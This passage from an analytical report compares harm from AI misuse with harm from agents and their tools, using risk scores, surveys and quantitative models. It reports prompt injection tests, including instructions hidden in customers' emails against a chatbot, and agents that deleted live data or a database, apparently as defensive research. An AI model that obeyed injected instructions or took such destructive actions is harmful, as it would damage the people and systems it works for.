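In the AgentDojo banking test, Kodathala's gateway allowed payments only to known recipients. This blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and both models' success on ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80%. Claude Fable 5 had already resisted every injection in that test, so the gateway made it less useful with no measured benefit.

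The gateway may still be worth the cost. Suppose it blocks one legitimate payment in five, and each blocked payment takes $5 of an employee's time to sort out, for an average of $1 per payment. If a fraudulent payment would cost $10,000, the gateway saves money once it stops more than one fraud in every 10,000 payments. A company that pays the same suppliers every month would have fewer payments blocked, so the gateway would be worth using at a much lower rate of fraud.

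Warnings have fewer drawbacks than blocking. Wang and colleagues added a note after each tool result that named the hazard and its consequence, for instance that running the tests would delete live data. On replications where the models had usually done damage, the notes reduced harm to 1 of 40 runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though other models still did damage in up to 62% of runs. Repeating the rule the agent was supposed to follow helped much less. But somebody has to know about the hazard to write the warning, and it may then be easier to remove the hazard.

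A limit also has to work as intended. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed that the environments were connected.

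## Scores, expert judgement and risk models

Comparing the two risks as a whole requires estimating uncounted and future harm, because loss figures include only reported harm and tests cover only staged attacks. Security teams often score such threats on a scale, and surveys record executives' concerns. A few researchers have begun to build risk models that estimate harm in dollars. All of these methods rely on judgement, but a risk model makes it easier to see which judgements affect the result.

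### Likelihood times impact

A common way to score a threat is to rate its likelihood and its impact and multiply the two. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) does this for attacks on AI systems, rating each from 1 to 5. A likelihood of 1 means an attack takes considerable resources and has no public tools, while 5 means almost anyone could carry it out with automated tools. Impact ranges from a negligible loss of quality (1) to a catastrophe such as a leak of personal data (5). A product of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium and anything lower is low.

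They tried the method on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They wrote 50 hostile prompts and ran each three times, and about 80% of the attacks succeeded. They gave the risk from instructions hidden in emails a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5, which multiply to a score of 20, rated critical. After they improved the chatbot's defences, 15% of the attacks succeeded. The likelihood fell to 2 and the impact stayed at 5, which lowered the score to 10, rated medium.

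Attacks became less than a fifth as likely to succeed, but the score only halved. This happened because the numbers from 1 to 5 are ranks. A likelihood of 4 is higher than a likelihood of 2, but not necessarily twice as high, so a score that multiplies two ranks has no fixed relation to the expected harm.

Multiplying likelihood and impact ranks can put two threats in the wrong order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step on the impact scale means ten times the damage, from $1,000 at 1 to $10 million at 5, and that likelihoods of 2 and 4 mean yearly chances of 30% and 70%. A threat with likelihood 4 and impact 3 scores 12, which is high, and its expected loss is 70% of $100,000, or $70,000 a year. A threat with likelihood 2 and impact 5 scores only 10, which is medium, but its expected loss is 30% of $10 million, or $3 million a year, more than 40 times as much. This error is especially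 likely when comparing frequent small frauds with rare large breaches.

The likelihood scale in *STRIDE-AI* also measures how easy an attack is, not how often anyone tries it. Direct prompt injection gets the top rating because it takes little skill, although incident catalogues contain few victims of prompt injection of any kind. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that the scores depend heavily on the analyst. If one analyst rates a threat 3 and 4 on the two scales and another rates it 4 and 5, multiplying the ratings gives 12, which is high, and 20, which is critical. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) similarly consider the high, medium and low labels on risk charts subjective and too coarse to track small changes in what AI can do.

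OWASP, which publishes the top-ten list of agent risks, also rates flaws in agents with its AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The system starts with the standard severity score for a software flaw and adjusts it for features of the agent that could make the flaw more damaging, such as its autonomy, tools and memory. The result measures how severe a flaw is in a particular kind of agent, not how many companies have the flaw or how often attackers exploit it. The system doesn't score a fraudster's use of a chatbot to write phishing emails, because that involves no flaw in an agent.

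Scores like these can help a company decide which of its own flaws to fix first. But adding them up doesn't give a meaningful total for misuse or for agents, because two threats that each score 10 don't necessarily do as much harm together as one that scores 20.

### What executives worry about

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, produced with the consulting firm Accenture, surveyed about 800 leaders on both kinds of risk. Data leaks associated with generative AI were their top AI concern for 2026, with 34%, followed by the advance of attackers' capabilities, with 29%. In the 2025 edition, attackers' capabilities came first, with 47%.

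The World Economic Forum calls this a striking reversal, but it doesn't establish that concern has shifted from misuse to ecosystem risk. The five-point lead is small enough to be chance in a sample of that size. The fall from 47% to 29% is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that leaders have become less afraid of attackers. If respondents could choose only one concern, more worry about leaks would reduce the share choosing attackers even if nobody had become less worried about attackers.

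"Data leaks" is also a broader category than ecosystem risk, because it can include shadow AI leaks that involve no agent or connector. Like IBM's studies, the survey represents organisations, not individuals.

The World Economic Forum reports that 87% of respondents identified AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025. But the chart with this result shows whether respondents thought each risk had increased or decreased, so the 87% are probably those who thought this risk had increased, a larger share than for any other risk. Many of them may have thought that fraud had increased too.

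The report came out in January 2026, before Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview and the wave of attacks with Artex. Leaders asked the same questions today might well put attackers first again. Such a survey is good evidence of what organisations are preparing for, but weak evidence of where the harm will be, because most respondents have no better data than the incident records.

### How to turn an attack into an annual loss

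Instead of asking experts which risk is larger, researchers can ask them smaller questions and calculate the answer. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack. Many of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risk. Their scenarios range from an amateur who sends phishing emails to a state agency that steals missile designs. In each one, the annual harm is

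attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In the earlier formula, H = N × p × s, the number of attackers and their attempts together make up N.

To estimate an attack's chance of success, the researchers split it into stages from the ATT&CK catalogue, such as getting into a network, gaining higher privileges and copying data out. They assume that the attacker must complete every stage, so they multiply the chances of success at each stage, given success at the one before. Small improvements at each stage can therefore compound. If an attack has nine stages, each with a 74% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 7% of the time (0.74⁹ ≈ 0.07). If AI raised each chance to 80%, the attack would succeed about 13% of the time (0.80⁹ ≈ 0.13), or about twice as often.

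Murray and colleagues first estimated the harm in a world where AI gives attackers no real help. In one scenario, ransomware gangs of about ten people attack small and medium-sized companies. The researchers estimated 10 such gangs, each making 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and about $0.8 million in damage per successful attack. The total is about $102 million a year. Most of this is recovery costs, because only about 30% of victims pay the ransom.

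These numbers are rough because gangs don't report their failed attempts. Three ways of estimating the attempts per gang gave 150, 350 and 400, and the researchers settled on 200. They considered anything from 75 to 500 attempts per gang plausible, and anything from 1 to 40 gangs. The annual loss would be about $4 million with both numbers at the bottom of their ranges and about $1 billion with both at the top.

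To add AI to the calculation, the researchers needed to link what a model can do in a test to what a gang could do with it. They used two sets of test tasks, Cybench (capture-the-flag exercises) and BountyBench (real security flaws). An expert looks at one task, assumes it is the hardest the AI can solve, and estimates each part of the calculation for a gang that has this AI. Some of the links are weak. For example, the estimate for ransom negotiations relies on Cybench because Cybench includes cryptography, though the researchers admit that neither test is ideal. They also had no test of deceiving people, the kind of attack where the evidence that AI helps is strongest.

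Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for the ransomware scenario. They used a form of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, discuss their reasons and then answer again. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Because one scenario required 50 such sets of numbers from each expert, the researchers used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. They instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five specialists with different backgrounds.

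Finally, the researchers combined the experts' uncertainty in a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for each part of the calculation from that expert's range, and multiplied the values. Repeating this many thousands of times produced a range of possible losses and showed how likely each was, based on the panel's estimates.

### What the nine risk models found

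With the best AI of October 2025, the estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. The increase came sometimes from more attackers and sometimes from a higher chance of success or greater damage. But Murray and colleagues included only scenarios in which they expected AI to help noticeably, so the result can't be generalized to all cyberattacks.

The estimated harm from state espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies was lower with AI than without it. The simulated experts thought that AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. However, part of the drop probably comes from how they expressed uncertainty. Even a small chance of a very large loss raises the average estimate. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than those in the estimates without AI, which lowered the average even where their best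 guess had hardly changed.

The results for ransomware against smaller companies show how wide the uncertainty is:

| Capability of the AI | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Most likely | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| A model that solves all the test tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

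These figures come from the simulated experts. The most likely loss with the AI of October 2025 is almost the same as the $102 million without AI, but the two figures can't be compared to measure AI's effect, because the $102 million comes from multiplying single best guesses rather than from a simulation. The human experts expected AI to increase the harm much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as much.

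The human estimates had problems too. One expert's value for a gang with AI was only a third of the value without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same answer for every task, however difficult. An earlier pilot, reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), had also found wide disagreement. The researchers told experts to assume that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI, then asked how likely it was to succeed with AI. The average answers were 30 to 35% with the models of the time and 40 to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

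The nine risk models also leave out things that would reduce the harm. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of the AI, without safeguards, and that defenders don't respond by improving their defences. They suggest multiplying the estimates by the chance that an attacker gets access, which would lower them wherever safeguards work.

However, AI has improved a great deal since October 2025. The best AI model in the study solved only about half of the Cybench tasks, whereas newer ones have broken into AISI's hardened network without help. The estimates for an AI model that solves every task may therefore be closer to the present situation. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The risk models are more useful for finding the source of a disagreement, because two people who reach different totals can check whether they disagree about the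 number of gangs, the chance of success or the damage.

### Whether simulated experts can replace human ones

Most of the nine results depend on simulated experts, so it matters whether a language model can stand in for an expert. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested this on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a security test, described the agent and the other agents' scores to a simulated panel, and asked for an estimate of the missing score. For the two most advanced models tested, estimated and actual scores had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and tests, the estimates became little better than noise. This suggests that the panels were using real information about the agents, as a good expert would.

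The simulated experts were worse at judging their own uncertainty. The true score fell within their plausible range in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the test. Ranges that are too narrow seriously weaken a risk model, because rare, very large losses can dominate the average.

Lorenz and Fritz also used simulated panels to repeat three studies that had used human experts. The simulated and human panels agreed on most questions. They differed most on forecasts for the distant future and on open-ended counts, such as the number of gangs. Lorenz and Fritz traced one persistent gap in the ransomware study to an ambiguous question, and the panels gave consistent answers after the two researchers clarified it. Fritz is also an author of the SaferAI study, so this is not a fully independent check. Estimating a test score from similar scores is also much easier than estimating how many criminals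 will take up a new tool, for which there may be no similar figures.

### A Bayesian network for phishing

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend Bayesian networks, which make the connections between estimates visible. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain and arrows show which nodes affect which others. Each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. When new evidence changes one node, a computer updates the rest.

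Their example is about whether an employee opens a malicious email. It includes factors that help the attacker, such as how well AI writes, and factors that help the defender, such as email filters. It is only an illustration, and they don't calculate a risk from it.

A smaller network with invented numbers shows how the method works. Suppose AI writes half of all phishing emails, a filter lets through 20% of them whoever wrote them, and employees open 30% of the AI-written emails that arrive but only 10% of the others. The chance that an employee opens a given phishing email is

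0.20 × (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.04

or 4%. If criminals switched to AI for all their emails, the chance would rise to 6%. If the company then installed a filter that let through only 10%, it would fall to 3%, lower than at the start. The network also works backwards. At the start, AI wrote half of the emails but accounts for three-quarters of those that employees open (0.15 / 0.20).

Research can supply some of the numbers for a real network. In one experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, people clicked on links in 54% of personalised phishing emails written by an automated system, about the same rate as for emails written by human experts. The rate for traditional phishing was 12%. The same study found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could recognise 97.25% of malicious emails without raising a false alarm. If a filter worked as well in practice, fewer than 2% of the automated emails would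 both arrive and get a click (0.54 × 0.0275 ≈ 0.015), far below the 12% for traditional phishing without such a filter. A real filter would probably do worse, since attackers would adapt to it, but the comparison shows how much a model of misuse can overstate the harm if it leaves out defenders.

The method needs good data, and Jackson and colleagues found that extracting it from existing reports will take a lot more work. Like Hughes and colleagues, they warn that security companies have a reason to overstate threats. Someone must also keep revising the network, because criminals change their methods. They suggest testing whether a network that contains only earlier data would have predicted new incidents, such as the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025.

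### The need for a matching model of agents

All of these calculations concern misuse. The nine SaferAI scenarios each begin with a criminal or a state using AI against somebody else, not with a hijacked email assistant or a coding agent that deletes its owner's database. The general method, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, has a wider scope. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) intend it for cyberattacks, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control of AI, but not for more diffuse harms that build up over time.

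Researchers could apply the same approach to agents by multiplying the number of harmful runs, n × h × q in the earlier formula, by the average damage. They would first need better figures for h, the share of runs in which an agent meets a hazard, and an estimate of the harm that would happen without AI.

Shared components require special care because many companies can suffer a breach at once, for example when their connectors rely on the same code package. A Bayesian network can represent this with one node for the package and an arrow to each company that uses it. Jackson and colleagues mention that engineers have used such networks for chemical plants, where a small failure in one unit can set off a disaster, and see a parallel with autonomous agents.

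Without a matching model for agents, a comparison puts a dollar estimate for misuse next to scores and demonstrations for agents. Neither the dollar estimate nor the lack of a limit on losses from agents shows which risk is larger, because both depend on which risk researchers have modelled. The nine misuse estimates also don't add up to a total for misuse, since they leave out sexualised deepfakes and most fraud against individuals.

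### How a rare disaster can reverse the ranking

Even with matching risk models, which risk is larger could depend on events that have never happened. The figures in this example are invented. Criminals commit 100,000 frauds a year at an average loss of $5,000, for a total of $500 million. A tenth of these losses would not have happened without AI, so misuse adds $50 million of harm. Agents and their tools cause 200 breaches a year at an average loss of $200,000, for a total of $40 million.

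A 1% chance each year that a component shared by thousands of companies fails and causes $5 billion of damage would add $50 million to the expected annual loss. A 1% annual chance of a $10 billion misuse disaster would add $100 million.

| What the estimate includes | Misuse | Ecosystem risk | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary losses only | $50 million | $40 million | Misuse |
| Plus a 1% chance of a $5 billion component failure | $50 million | $90 million | Ecosystem risk |
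| Plus a 1% chance of a $10 billion misuse disaster | $150 million | $90 million | Misuse |

The ranking of the two risks changes twice, even though ordinary frauds and breaches stay the same. If the two disasters are independent, neither happens in about 98% of years, and in those years misuse does slightly more harm. A small company might reasonably plan for a year without either disaster, but an insurer or a government has to consider the average, or the chance that losses exceed what it can pay.

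The ordinary losses are also less certain than they look. If AI were responsible for 7% of the frauds instead of 10%, misuse would add $35 million of harm, and ecosystem risk would be larger even without a disaster. The example counts every breach as new harm, but if half would have happened anyway through other software, agents and tools would add $20 million of harm instead of $40 million.

The chance of a disaster is the hardest number to check. In this example, ecosystem risk exceeds ordinary misuse if the chance of a component failure is above 0.2%, because 0.2% of $5 billion is $10 million, the gap between the two ordinary totals. Connected agents have been in wide use for only a few years, so the records are too short to distinguish a chance of 0.1% a year from one of 0.3%. Murray and colleagues note that experts also find it difficult to estimate extreme losses by intuition, and recommend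 modelling them separately.

Other industries regulate very rare disasters. US aviation rules, which Murray and colleagues cite as an example, require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. But aviation authorities know how many hours aircraft fly and investigate crashes, whereas there is no comparable count of hours in use for agents, and many of their failures are never investigated.
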